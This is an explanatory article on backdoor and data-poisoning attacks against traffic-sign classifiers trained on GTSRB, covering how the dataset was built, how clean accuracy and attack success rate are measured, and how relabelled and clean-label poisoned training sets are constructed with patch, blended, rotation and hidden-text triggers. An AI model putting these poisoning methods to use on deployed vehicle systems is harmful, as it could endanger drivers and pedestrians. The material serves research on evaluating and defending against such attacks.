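# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on traffic-sign classifiers: the German benchmark (GTSRB) and how attack success is measured

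## The dataset, the classifier and the kinds of attack

A backdoor attack on an image classifier corrupts it during training. In the usual version, the attacker adds a small mark, called the trigger, to some of the training images so that the classifier learns to associate the mark with a class the attacker has chosen. The trained classifier labels ordinary images correctly and makes mistakes only when the trigger appears. Researchers often study traffic signs, partly because the harm is easy to picture (a stop sign taken for a speed limit) and partly because a large public dataset exists, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). They usually report two numbers for an attack on GTSRB. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the classifier assigns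 to the attacker's chosen class.

### From camera to class

A traffic-sign classifier takes a small picture of one sign and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A car's camera captures a whole street scene, so a detector first draws boxes around the parts that might be signs, and the classifier then classifies the contents of each box. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the traffic-sign backdoor, used a network that performs both steps in three parts. The first part extracts visual features, the second proposes regions, and the third assigns each region to a sign type or to "not a traffic sign". Other detectors find and classify signs in a single pass.

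Traffic-sign recognition systems are now common in cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 use windshield cameras to recognize signs. They also found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so a single camera frame does not determine what the driver sees on the dashboard.

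GTSRB tests only the classifier. Each image shows one sign, which a person has already located and cropped, and each sign belongs to one of 43 classes. A model trained on it has no output for "not a sign". Every attack success rate on GTSRB therefore applies only when an earlier stage has found the sign and cropped it properly, and no GTSRB experiment can show whether an attack would hide a sign from the detector. Detection has a separate benchmark, the German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark, which *SMDDFNet* (2025) describes as 900 full scenes with zero to six signs in each.

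### The making of GTSRB

GTSRB began as a competition at a neural-network conference in 2011. To build it, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues drove around Germany in daytime in March, October and November 2010 and recorded about 10 hours of video at 25 frames per second (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). They labelled 144,769 images from the video, covering 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes, and then reduced the collection.

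GTSRB's images come from tracks. A track is the run of images that shows one physical sign as the car approaches it. It may contain up to 250 nearly identical images if the car is moving slowly, but only five if it is moving fast. Using every image would have over-represented signs that cars pass slowly, such as stop signs and low speed limits. The GTSRB team therefore discarded tracks with fewer than 30 images, then classes with fewer than nine tracks, and took 30 evenly spaced images from each remaining track. They kept 30 images rather than one because a sign's appearance changes during the approach. A distant sign is tiny, a close one is often blurred by motion, and the light and angle change along the way.

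The remaining 51,840 images are divided very unequally among 43 classes. Speed-limit signs make up about a third of the dataset, while the nine-track rule allows a class to have as few as 270 images, about half a percent of the total. The signs measure from 15×15 to 222×193 pixels, and each image includes a margin of about 10% around the sign.

The split into training and test data comes from the competition's two rounds. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011), in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, divided the images into three sets of roughly 50%, 25% and 25%. The second set was the test set for the online round, and the organisers then released its labels and added it to the training data. The third became the permanent test set. They drew the sets at random within each class but kept tracks whole, so that all 30 images of a sign were in the same set. Otherwise a classifier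 could score well on a test image because the training data included the same sign one frame earlier.

The standard figures are 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images, and *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) still uses them unchanged. Since every track has 30 images, it is easy to work out how many physical signs lie behind them:

- test set: 12,630 ÷ 30 = 421 signs exactly
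- training set: 39,209 ÷ 30 = 1,306.97, so 1,307 signs, with one image missing
- together: 1,307 + 421 = 1,728 signs, and 1,728 × 30 = 51,840

The missing image explains why published totals differ slightly. *DARTS* (2018), for example, gives 51,839, which is the sum of the two released sets.

The number of physical signs matters when interpreting any result, because images of the same sign tend to succeed or fail together. The twelve thousand test images show only 421 signs, fewer than ten per class on average. A class that only just met the nine-track minimum would have about two signs in the test set.

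The training files keep the tracks in order, so a validation set should consist of whole tracks, as the official one does. The organisers shuffled the test files so that nobody could guess a label from neighbouring images. The test images still come from 421 approaches to 421 signs, although *Co-domain Embedding using Deep Quadruplet Networks for Unseen Traffic Sign Recognition* (2017) describes them as not forming tracks, which is true only of how the files are arranged.

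Researchers resize the images before training because most networks need inputs of one fixed size, and 32×32 pixels is a common choice on GTSRB. Resizing stretches a sign 15 pixels wide and removes most of the detail from one 200 pixels wide. A trigger of "3×3 pixels" may be measured on the resized image, in which case it corresponds to no constant size on the original photographs. Some researchers also enlarge the training set. *DARTS* used shifted perspectives and mirror images to bring every class up to 2,000 images, 86,000 in all. A poisoning rate (altered training images divided by all training images) of 1% means 860 images in that set and 392 in the standard one, so readers need to know which total a rate refers to.

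### How well people and networks do

Stallkamp and colleagues tested people on the same images to find out how hard the task is. Each of 32 volunteers classified about 400 random test images, shown in the original size, enlarged, and with the contrast raised. Together they got 98.84% right. The team then picked the best of eight candidates in a trial and had that person classify all 12,630 test images over several sessions. This person got 99.22% right, and most of the mistakes were on speed-limit signs whose digits were too small to read.

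A committee of convolutional neural networks (networks that pass small learned filters across an image) beat both, with 99.46%. The table compares these results with later ones. Four of its entries come from *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, and are for networks trained only on clean data. The leaderboard entry comes from the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which hosts the benchmark.

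| Who or what classified the test images | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with spatial transformers | 99.71% | Institut für Neuroinformatik |
| Committee of convolutional networks | 99.46% | Stallkamp and colleagues |
| Best single person | 99.22% | Stallkamp and colleagues |
| Average of 32 people | 98.84% | Stallkamp and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 98.84% | Wu and colleagues |
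| PreAct-ResNet18 | 98.11% | Wu and colleagues |
| VGG19-BN | 98.01% | Wu and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 97.60% | Wu and colleagues |
| Linear classifier on hand-made features | 95.68% | Stallkamp and colleagues |

The networks from the 2020s do worse than a committee from the original competition, probably because they were trained differently. Wu and colleagues used a basic training recipe so that attacks and defences could be compared fairly, while the committee pooled many networks and trained them on randomly distorted copies of the images. The basic recipe is the relevant one for backdoor work, and readers should expect it to give a clean accuracy of about 98% to 99%. An unpoisoned model at 94% would suggest a mistake in the setup.

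So the task is easy, and even the linear classifier gets more than 95%. This is a drawback in a benchmark for comparing classifiers, but it suits backdoor research. An attacker wants the poisoned model to pass for a normal one, and when a normal model scores 98%, a loss of two points is visible. There is also less ordinary error to mistake for an attack. PreAct-ResNet18 gets about 239 of the 12,630 GTSRB test images wrong. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 200 kinds of object, the same network gets 42% wrong, which would make it much harder to tell which errors the trigger had caused. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem on a large scale. The TrojAI programme, run by the US intelligence community's research agency, trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, to test detection tools. The tools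 kept raising false alarms over models that were merely bad at some class, so the organisers had to make their models as accurate as they could.

Accuracy is high on average but low in some classes. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) reports close to 98% accuracy for a ResNet18 on GTSRB, but notably low accuracy in classes 21 and 27 after training on clean data. Errors also cluster among signs that look alike. In the original competition, most methods that misread a speed limit mistook it for another speed limit. An attack whose source or target is one of these classes therefore starts from a different baseline error rate than an attack on the stop sign, which has a unique shape.

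### Three attacks on one stop sign

The literature uses "attack" for several different things, and what an evaluation has to measure depends on which one is meant. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by the attacker's aim and the stage at which the attacker intervenes. The categories are easiest to follow through the example of a car that has to recognise a stop sign.

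In an evasion attack, the attacker exploits a flaw already in the trained network, without interfering with its training. The attacker uses a computer search to find a pattern that pushes similar networks towards a wrong answer, then sticks a patch with that pattern on the sign. The altered image is called an adversarial example. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes an attack that uses patches along the edges of signs. In camera tests against a GTSRB network whose workings the attackers knew, close to 80% of attempts succeeded, and the success rate fell as the distance grew.

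In availability poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data simply to make the classifier perform badly. Mislabelling enough stop signs has this effect. The attack has no trigger, so the car misclassifies ordinary stop signs with nothing stuck to them, at least some of the time. Vassilev and colleagues note that the usual performance metrics tend to expose the attack, because accuracy falls.

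In a backdoor attack, an attacker might add stop signs with a small yellow square to the training data under the label "speed limit". The trained network still recognises ordinary stop signs and every other sign in the acceptance test, but it classifies a roadside stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit. The attacker has to act both during training and in front of the camera. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The evaluation needs both clean accuracy and attack success rate, because clean accuracy alone would not reveal the backdoor and attack success rate alone would not show whether the network still worked on ordinary signs.

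In a fourth category, targeted poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training so that the classifier mislabels a few particular inputs, such as photographs of the stop sign at one junction. The attack needs no trigger, and overall accuracy barely changes because the classifier still labels most stop signs correctly.

Evasion and backdoor attacks are the easiest to confuse, since in both cases a sign with something stuck to it is misclassified. Reese and colleagues concede that the two behave very similarly, so a detection tool that finds a patch with a strong effect may have found either. The difference is that a backdoor depends on the model having been trained on poisoned data. An arbitrary yellow square should have far less effect on a network that never saw such data, whereas an optimised patch often works on unpoisoned networks too. Researchers have also used adversarial patterns as backdoor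 triggers. The success rate for such a trigger combines the effect of the poisoning with the effect the pattern would have had anyway, and only a comparison with an unpoisoned model can separate them.

### Which class the trigger leads to

An attacker who plants a trigger also has to choose the class *η(y)* that the classifier should assign to a sign of true class *y* once the trigger is on it. Most published attacks use one of four rules for this choice.

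The narrowest attack has one source class and one target class. For example, the network classifies stop signs with the trigger, a yellow square, as speed limits, so *η*(stop) = speed limit. Gu and colleagues call this a single-target attack. It doesn't specify a result for other signs with the trigger, such as yield signs. If the only marked images in training are stop signs, the network may well learn the simpler rule that a yellow square on any sign means a speed limit. Reese and colleagues addressed this in their synthetic sign images by also putting the trigger on signs of other classes and leaving those labels correct. The network then has to use both the sign and the mark. They call such a trigger class-conditional, and some of their models had as many as four triggers.

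In an all-to-one attack, every class has the same target: *η(y)* = *t* for all *y*. The definition of attack success rate at the start was written for this rule. It is also the simpler rule for a network to learn, because the trigger alone determines the predicted class. Reese and colleagues call this kind of attack a global trigger.

All-to-all attacks shift each class to the next one, *η(y)* = *y* + 1, with the last class wrapping round to the first. Gu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, where a 3 carrying the trigger was classified as a 4. The output depends on both the trigger and the original class, so the network must still recognise the original class. On GTSRB it would have to do this for 43 classes.

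Finally, the attacker may give each marked image a random wrong label. This attack has no target class, so the usual attack success rate does not apply. The attacker wants accuracy on marked images to collapse, and Gu and colleagues reported that accuracy for their version with American signs.

Papers do not always state clearly which rule they used, and the choice matters because there are so many possible pairs of source and target. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 pairs for the ten digits, but GTSRB has 43 × 42 = 1,806. A study that reports only one pair therefore covers a tiny fraction of them. The pairs also differ in difficulty, since an attacker can much more easily make a classifier confuse two neighbouring speed limits than a stop sign and a speed limit.

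### What the attacker controls

How serious an attack success rate is depends on how much access the attacker needed. With limited access, the attacker can change only labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) covers backdoors of this kind and how to audit a training set for them. In the standard dirty-label attack, which is more common, the attacker adds or alters a limited number of images and also sets their labels.

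In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters images but does not control their labels, and every altered image keeps a label that a human checker would accept. Vassilev and colleagues consider this more realistic because in many settings the people who supply the data do not label it, but they add that it typically takes more poisoned images to work.

An attacker may also run the whole training. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who sends a network design to an outside company and gets the trained weights back. The customer does not fully trust the company, so they accept the model only if its accuracy on private test images is above some threshold, but a backdoored model meets that threshold. In the second scenario, the customer downloads a model and retrains it for a related task. Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoor in a network for American signs could still do damage after retraining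 on Swedish ones. Vassilev and colleagues add control of the source code as another means of attack.

Wu and colleagues use just two groups of attacks, which is often enough for reading a results table. In data-poisoning attacks, the attacker can manipulate only the training data. In what they call training-controllable attacks, the attacker also controls the training process and can adjust the trigger and the network's weights to fit each other. A training-controllable attack may therefore outperform a data-poisoning attack because the attacker has more control, not because the method is better.

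Some backdoor attacks need no poisoned images. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) starts from a network trained on clean data and modifies its parameters directly. On GTSRB, clean accuracy went from 98.0% to 97.6%, and the trigger worked on 75.0% of images with a small convolutional network and on 70.8% with a vision transformer. The paper attributes these fairly modest rates to the 43 classes that compete in the final layer, where the attack operates, and therefore calls GTSRB a relatively challenging benchmark. GTSRB is apparently hard to attack this way even though it is easy to classify. Because the attack alters no training images, it has no poisoning rate.

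## Building a poisoned training set by changing labels

Most backdoor attacks on GTSRB alter the training images, and in the standard dirty-label version the attacker also changes the labels. This procedure has barely changed since 2017. Papers differ mainly in the trigger and in how many images they poison, and the number of poisoned images is hard to compare across papers.

### The procedure

The attacker chooses a target class and one or more source classes, then selects the images to poison, usually at random. If the attacker picks 1,960 of GTSRB's 39,209 training images one by one, they will come from roughly 1,000 of the 1,307 physical signs, and most photographs of each sign will keep the right label. If the attacker picks whole tracks (all the photographs of a sign), the same number of images will come from only 65 signs. Picking one by one probably makes the backdoor easier to learn,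 because the training set then contains nearly identical photographs under two different labels, and the trigger is the only consistent difference between them.

Next come the trigger and the new label. Each training example is a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the image and *y* its label. Let *D* be the clean training set, *S* the selected examples, *G* the function that adds the trigger, and *η* the rule that gives the attacker's label for each true class. The poisoned examples are

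*P* = {(*G*(*x*), *η*(*y*)) : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *S*}

So the pair (photograph of a stop sign, "stop") becomes (the same photograph with a yellow square, "speed limit").

The attacker can mix *P* with the clean data in two ways. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BATT*, replace the original examples, which gives the training set

*D′* = (*D* − *S*) ∪ *P*

Gu and colleagues add the poisoned copies and keep the originals, so that *D′* = *D* ∪ *P*. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) defines the attack in the same way. Replacing the originals instead keeps the dataset the same size but removes correctly labelled images from the source classes.

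Finally, the victim trains a network *f* by adjusting its weights *θ* to minimise the total loss

Σ ℓ(*f_θ*(*x*), *y*), over all (*x*, *y*) in *D′*

where ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the label. The formula treats poisoned and clean examples alike. A network that calls every red octagon a stop sign gets all the poisoned stop signs wrong, and the easiest way to reduce that error is to use the trigger. The network can do this without getting worse at ordinary signs because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, most of the training set is clean and a deep network has plenty of spare capacity. When Gu and colleagues looked inside their poisoned sign network, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

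### BadNets on American signs

Most later work on GTSRB follows the traffic-sign experiment in *BadNets*, which used a different dataset. Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of American signs, each with a box drawn around the sign, and merged the signs into three broad classes: stop, speed limit and warning.

BadNets tested three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. It pasted the trigger near the bottom of the sign and scaled it using the sign's bounding box, but could not tilt it to match the sign because the dataset did not record the angle. The single-target attack changed the labels of stop signs bearing the trigger to "speed limit".

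| Network | Clean accuracy, all classes | Clean accuracy, speed limits | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not poisoned | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The attack worked, and Gu and colleagues concluded that the poisoned networks' average clean accuracy was close enough to normal to pass a validation test. The speed-limit results make this less convincing. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, while the average fell by less than three. Speed limit was the target class, so its training examples now included stop signs, which may be why its accuracy fell most. A customer who checked each class separately would have had good reason to reject that network.

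Gu and colleagues also ran the random-label version with the yellow square. Accuracy fell to 1.3% on marked signs and to 86.4% on clean signs. An unpoisoned network classified 82.0% of the same marked signs correctly, so the square alone accounted for some of the errors.

These percentages can't be compared directly with GTSRB results, because the American network had three classes rather than 43, had to locate the sign first, and was wrong about a tenth of the time before poisoning. Gu and colleagues also gave no poisoning rate for the signs, though they did vary the rate on handwritten digits. There, the attack succeeded when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set. A higher rate made the backdoor more reliable but increased the errors on clean digits.

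### Triggers on GTSRB

Xu, Li and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of triggers on GTSRB, because they held the other conditions fixed. They resized the images to 32×32 pixels, trained a ResNet-18 and set the poisoning rate to 5%, with the 30 km/h speed limit as the target. Without poisoning, the network had a clean accuracy of 97.51%.

The simplest trigger is a patch, which replaces the pixels in a small area. A white patch in the lower right corner of the image succeeded 94.79% of the time, with a clean accuracy of 97.39%. In GTSRB images, the corner usually shows the background, since the signs are mostly round or triangular and each crop includes a margin, so a corner patch is not equivalent to a sticker on a sign. A second patch attack, designed to work through a camera, succeeded 90.32% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by five points.

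A patch can be as small as one pixel. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* used such a trigger on GTSRB with seven source classes, changing the pixel by 75 on a scale of 255 in every colour channel. The researchers chose a target success rate of about 90% and looked for the lowest poisoning rate that would reach it, so the poisoning rate is the result of the experiment.

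A blended trigger is a second picture *k* laid faintly over the whole image *x*: *G*(*x*) = (1 − *α*)*x* + *αk*, where *α* is a small weight. In the comparison by Xu, Li and colleagues, it succeeded 85.39% of the time, with a clean accuracy of 97.53%. They also tested a sample-specific trigger, a faint pattern that differs for every image, which succeeded 100% of the time, with a clean accuracy of 98.27%. That accuracy is higher than the unpoisoned network's, so differences of less than a point between these networks are probably due to chance.

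In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) hid text in the images. They repeated the word "Apple" 100 times, converted the 500 characters into 4,000 bits, and wrote these over the least significant bits of the pixel values. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the text fills the lowest bit of each one and some of the second-lowest bits. No value changes by more than 3 out of 255, a difference people cannot see. They tested the attack on three pairs of GTSRB sign types. It succeeded on 92.6% to 98.9% of triggered images, and clean accuracy was about 97%.

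Li and colleagues also ran a control, which later papers should have copied more often, in which they changed the labels of the selected images without hiding any text in them. The success rates for the three pairs were 0%, 2% and 0%, so the network in the actual attack had learned to detect the hidden text.

Their second method used faint noise optimised to activate one particular neuron. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten kinds of object, this worked more than 90% of the time at every strength they tried, but on GTSRB the success rate passed 80% only when they made the noise considerably stronger.

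Warping bends the image slightly. It was the weakest trigger in the comparison by Xu, Li and colleagues, with 67.66% success on GTSRB compared with 96.81% on CIFAR-10. They do not explain the gap. Photographs of signs already vary in angle and shape, which may make a slight warp harder to recognise, but the implementation could also be responsible.

Rotation can serve as a trigger without any added pattern. In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) rotated images by 15, 30, 45 or 90 degrees, labelled them as the 20 km/h limit and added them to the training set. Rotating a picture normally leaves black triangles in its corners, which a network could learn as the trigger, so they cropped from a larger area of the original photograph. With stop signs as the only source class and a 45-degree rotation, four poisoned images made the network classify 69% of rotated stop signs as "20 km/h".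 Ten images raised this to 79% and 20 images to 90%. Clean accuracy stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of the unpoisoned network's 97.68%.

The 15-degree trigger was much weaker, succeeding 14.7% of the time with four images. Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary photographs already include slightly tilted signs, so a small rotation is hard to tell from normal variation. Attacking many source classes at once took far more images, and the success rate was 88.9% with 1,213 images and a 45-degree rotation.

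Xu, Li and colleagues nevertheless got 99.97% with a rotation of only 16 degrees. They used a higher poisoning rate and a different network and target, but they also rotated every remaining training image by a random angle of up to 10 degrees either way and kept its correct label, which taught the network to ignore other small rotations. They did the same with a sideways shift, using six pixels as the trigger and up to three pixels for the other images. The stated poisoning rate of 5% counts only the relabelled images, but the attacker altered nearly the whole dataset, which requires much more access than adding four rotated stop signs.

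| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Target | Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 5% | 30 km/h | ResNet-18 | 97.39% | 94.79% | Xu, Li and colleagues |
| Patch designed for cameras | 5% | 30 km/h | ResNet-18 | 92.23% | 90.32% | Xu, Li and colleagues |
| Blended picture | 5% | 30 km/h | ResNet-18 | 97.53% | 85.39% | Xu, Li and colleagues |
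| Sample-specific pattern | 5% | 30 km/h | ResNet-18 | 98.27% | 100.00% | Xu, Li and colleagues |
| Warp | 5% | 30 km/h | ResNet-18 | 97.02% | 67.66% | Xu, Li and colleagues |
| Rotation, 16° | 5%, other images also rotated | 30 km/h | ResNet-18 | 97.32% | 99.97% | Xu, Li and colleagues |
| Shift, 6 pixels | 5%, other images also shifted | 30 km/h | ResNet-18 | 96.77% | 99.92% | Xu, Li and colleagues |
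| Rotation, 45°, stop signs only | 0.05% | 20 km/h | GTSRB-CNN | 97.62% | 90.00% | Wu, Wang and colleagues |
| Rotation, 45°, many classes | 3% | 20 km/h | GTSRB-CNN | 97.42% | 88.87% | Wu, Wang and colleagues |
| Hidden text, stop signs only | Not given for this test | Speed limit | ResNet-18 | 96.78% | 92.59% | Li and colleagues |

The table does not rank the triggers by danger, because each row reports only one setting, and a trigger that does badly at one strength may do well at another. For example, the first of the two 45-degree rows has the higher success rate with a sixtieth of the poisoning rate, but its trigger only has to work on stop signs.

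### From a rate to a number of images

On GTSRB, a poisoning rate of 5% means changing the labels of about 1,960 of the 39,209 training images. Their effect depends on which class they are moved to, because the largest training class is more than ten times the size of the smallest. The largest is the 50 km/h limit, with 2,250 images (75 tracks). The smallest classes, which include the 20 km/h limit, have 210 images each (seven tracks).

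Adding *m* poisoned images to a class of *n* genuine ones makes the poisoned share of that class *m*/(*m* + *n*). With 1,960 poisoned images, the share is 90% for the 20 km/h limit (1,960 ÷ 2,170) and 47% for the 50 km/h limit (1,960 ÷ 4,210).

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Share of the 20 km/h class (210 genuine) | Share of the stop class (780 genuine) | Share of the 50 km/h class (2,250 genuine) |
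|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 | 16% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 196 | 48% | 20% | 8% |
| 1% | 392 | 65% | 33% | 15% |
| 5% | 1,960 | 90% | 72% | 47% |
| 10% | 3,921 | 95% | 83% | 64% |

An attack at 1% on the 20 km/h limit therefore changes its target class more than an attack at 5% on the 50 km/h limit. A larger change is easier to detect, because anyone who counts the images in each class would notice if the rarest speed limit had become one of the most common signs. The network may also learn less about what a real 20 km/h sign looks like if nine in ten of the examples in that class carry the trigger.

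Overall clean accuracy would hardly reveal such damage. The 20 km/h limit has only 60 of the 12,630 test images, so a network that misread all of them would lose less than half a percentage point. In the rotation attack with 1,213 images, poisoned examples made up 85% of the 20 km/h class, and clean accuracy fell by 0.26 points, or about 33 test images. Those errors could be spread evenly over the signs or include half of the 20 km/h test images, and only per-class accuracy would show which.

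The size of the source classes causes a similar problem when the attacker replaces images. GTSRB has 780 stop signs for training, which is 2% of the dataset, so an attack that replaces only stop signs cannot reach a poisoning rate of 5%. A rate of 0.5% would require relabeling a quarter of them.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) shows how this can go wrong, although with sound recordings of vehicles rather than signs. The attack relabelled trucks as cars at a rate of 0.5%, which was about 26% of the 182 trucks in the training set. The model then classified 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the trigger, so the high success rate was not evidence of a backdoor. The paper concludes that the model had too few correctly labelled trucks left to learn the class. However, about 135 remained, and testing that explanation would require knowing how often a clean model makes the same mistake.

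There is also no agreement about what to divide by. A paper that reports a rate of 5% on GTSRB might mean any of the following:

- 1,960 images replaced, which is 5% of the original set.
- 1,960 images added, which is 5% of the original set but 4.8% of the enlarged one.
- 2,064 images added, which is 5% of the enlarged set. Wu, Wang and colleagues define the rate this way.
- 39 images, which is 5% of the stop signs, if the rate refers to a single source class.

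Li and colleagues used the last definition for single-target attacks, calculating the rate as a share of the source class. Their hidden text needed a rate of 4% on CIFAR-10 to succeed 96.6% of the time, and 22% on GTSRB to succeed 95.1% of the time. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so 4% is 200 images. On GTSRB, 22% of the stop signs would be 172 images, or 0.44% of the training set. The attack may therefore have needed no more images on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, so the higher rate isn't strong evidence that GTSRB is harder to poison. The exact number of GTSRB images is uncertain because Li and colleagues name their other sign types only as "speed limit" and "warning", and each of those covers several GTSRB classes.

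Poisoning more of the training set does not always make an attack stronger, at least when the defender tries to remove the backdoor. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) tested a ResNet-18 on GTSRB at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, and measured success after the defender had fine-tuned the network (trained it further to make it forget the trigger). With one kind of fine-tuning, the new attack's success rate rose from 74.81% at 5% poisoning to 84.12% at 0.5%, while that of an older sample-specific attack fell from 90.09% to 61.17%. The older attack did better at 5% and the new one at 0.5%, so a single poisoning rate is a poor basis for ranking them.

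A paper can avoid most of this confusion by giving the number of poisoned images from each source class and the number of genuine images in the target class. Readers also need to know whether the attacker replaced images or added them, and whether the attacker altered any others. They can then calculate whichever rate they prefer.

### Changing labels and nothing else

An attacker who controls only the labels, such as a company hired to label photographs, can still plant a backdoor, but the trigger must be something that already appears in some of the images. The control experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that relabelling arbitrary images does not work, because those images have nothing in common for the network to learn.

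*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two neural networks to find a suitable feature. The first generates two versions of an image that differ in some respect unrelated to its class. The second learns to tell the versions apart, then scores the real training images by how strongly they show the feature. The attacker relabels the highest-scoring images as the target class. At test time, the first network generates a version of the input that shows the feature strongly. On GTSRB and most of the other datasets, the feature was mainly colour.

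In an all-to-one test on GTSRB, the attack had a success rate of 96.0% against a PreAct-ResNet18 at a poisoning rate of 1%, with clean accuracy of 95.9%. Its success rate was also above 90% on three other kinds of network. The earlier label-only attacks it was compared with failed on GTSRB.

A label-only attack can lower accuracy on clean images. If a colouring is common enough to serve as a trigger, some ordinary test images will have it too, and the network may assign them to the target class. Xu, Yang and colleagues report that their attack lowered clean accuracy on GTSRB by less than one point. Their poisoned network's 95.9% is still more than two points below the 98.11% that an unpoisoned network of the same design reached in *BackdoorBench*. Most of that gap must come from differences in training, so it is better to compare the poisoned network with the clean one from the same study.

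An average can also hide a large loss of accuracy in one class. In a single-target test on CIFAR-10, an earlier label-only attack called FLIP lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points overall but by 13.3 points in the source class. The BadNets result with the bomb trigger was similar, except that the target class lost accuracy.

The definition of the poisoning rate changed even within this one study. The version that Xu, Yang and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 defined it as a share of the whole training set, while the revised text defines it as a share of the images outside the target class. The change makes little difference for an all-to-one attack on GTSRB, where 1% is 392 images by the first definition and between 370 and 390 by the second, depending on the target. For an attack with a single source class, the same change could make the number of poisoned images many times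 smaller.

According to the revised text, the network that adds the trigger needs the true class of each sign, which the researchers supplied in the experiments. The network also redraws the whole image. The 96.0% therefore applies to an attacker who already knows which sign the camera has photographed and can change the picture before it reaches the classifier.

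## Poisoning that leaves the labels correct

Relabelled images are easy to find if someone looks for them. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) put 100 of them among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They then trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean and used it to rank every image in the full set by how badly its label fitted. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, several of them plainly mislabelled.

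A clean-label attack leaves every label correct. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so a 50 km/h sign with a faint pattern over it keeps the label "50 km/h". After training, the attacker puts the same pattern on a stop sign and hopes the network will classify it as a 50 km/h limit. On GTSRB this usually works less well than relabelling, and the size of the target class limits how many images the attacker can poison.

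### Why correct labels make a trigger harder to learn

A network learns most from the examples it gets wrong. The usual loss is ℓ = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the example's label, and each training step raises the score for that label in proportion to 1 − *p*. If the network already gives the correct label of an ordinary 50 km/h sign a probability of 0.99, then 1 − *p* is only 0.01, and the network learns little about a trigger placed on the sign. If a stop sign with the trigger is relabelled "50 km/h", that label might start with a probability of 0.01. This makes 1 − *p* about a hundred times larger, and the network has to learn the trigger because nothing else in the image predicts the label.

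Correct labels cause a second difficulty at test time. An attacker who can change labels trains the network on stop signs that carry the trigger and are labelled as the class the attacker wants. A clean-label training set contains no such examples. The network may learn to associate the trigger with 50 km/h signs and still recognise a stop sign that carries it, because the octagon affects the classification more than the trigger does.

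The trigger can still work because it appears in no other class, which makes it reliable evidence for the target class. The attacker must make the network depend on it. On CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues needed only about 75 relabelled images for a very successful attack. With correct labels, even 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, gave a success rate above 50% for only one of the ten possible targets. Turner and colleagues then altered the images slightly to make their content harder to classify, although a person would still agree with the labels. With 75 of these images, the success rate passed 50% for half the target classes. The loss on the altered images was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, so the network was relying on the trigger.

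An attacker can also look for images that are already hard. Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, compared random selection with several ways of picking unusual images from the target class, which on GTSRB was the 30 km/h limit. These are their success rates for a ResNet18 with 20% of the target class altered:

| Trigger | GTSRB, random images | GTSRB, best selection | CIFAR-10, random images | CIFAR-10, best selection |
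|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 6.13% | 21.33% | 78.28% | 99.26% |
| Blended picture | 48.91% | 51.54% | 44.26% | 67.81% |
| Sinusoidal pattern | 48.67% | 58.88% | 78.45% | 90.49% |

Choosing hard images helped much less on GTSRB. Nguyen and colleagues point out that traffic signs look very different from the photographs they used to judge which images were unusual. Another likely reason is that GTSRB has few hard images to choose from. All 30 km/h signs have the same design, and each physical sign appears in 30 similar photographs, while photographs of aeroplanes vary much more.

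The 6.13% for the patch may not reflect a backdoor. About 5.7% of GTSRB's test images (720 of 12,630) are 30 km/h signs. If the calculation included them, a network that ignored the patch would still score about 5.7%. An attack that added a corner patch and changed the labels reached 94.79% on the same target class, although it used several times as many poisoned images.

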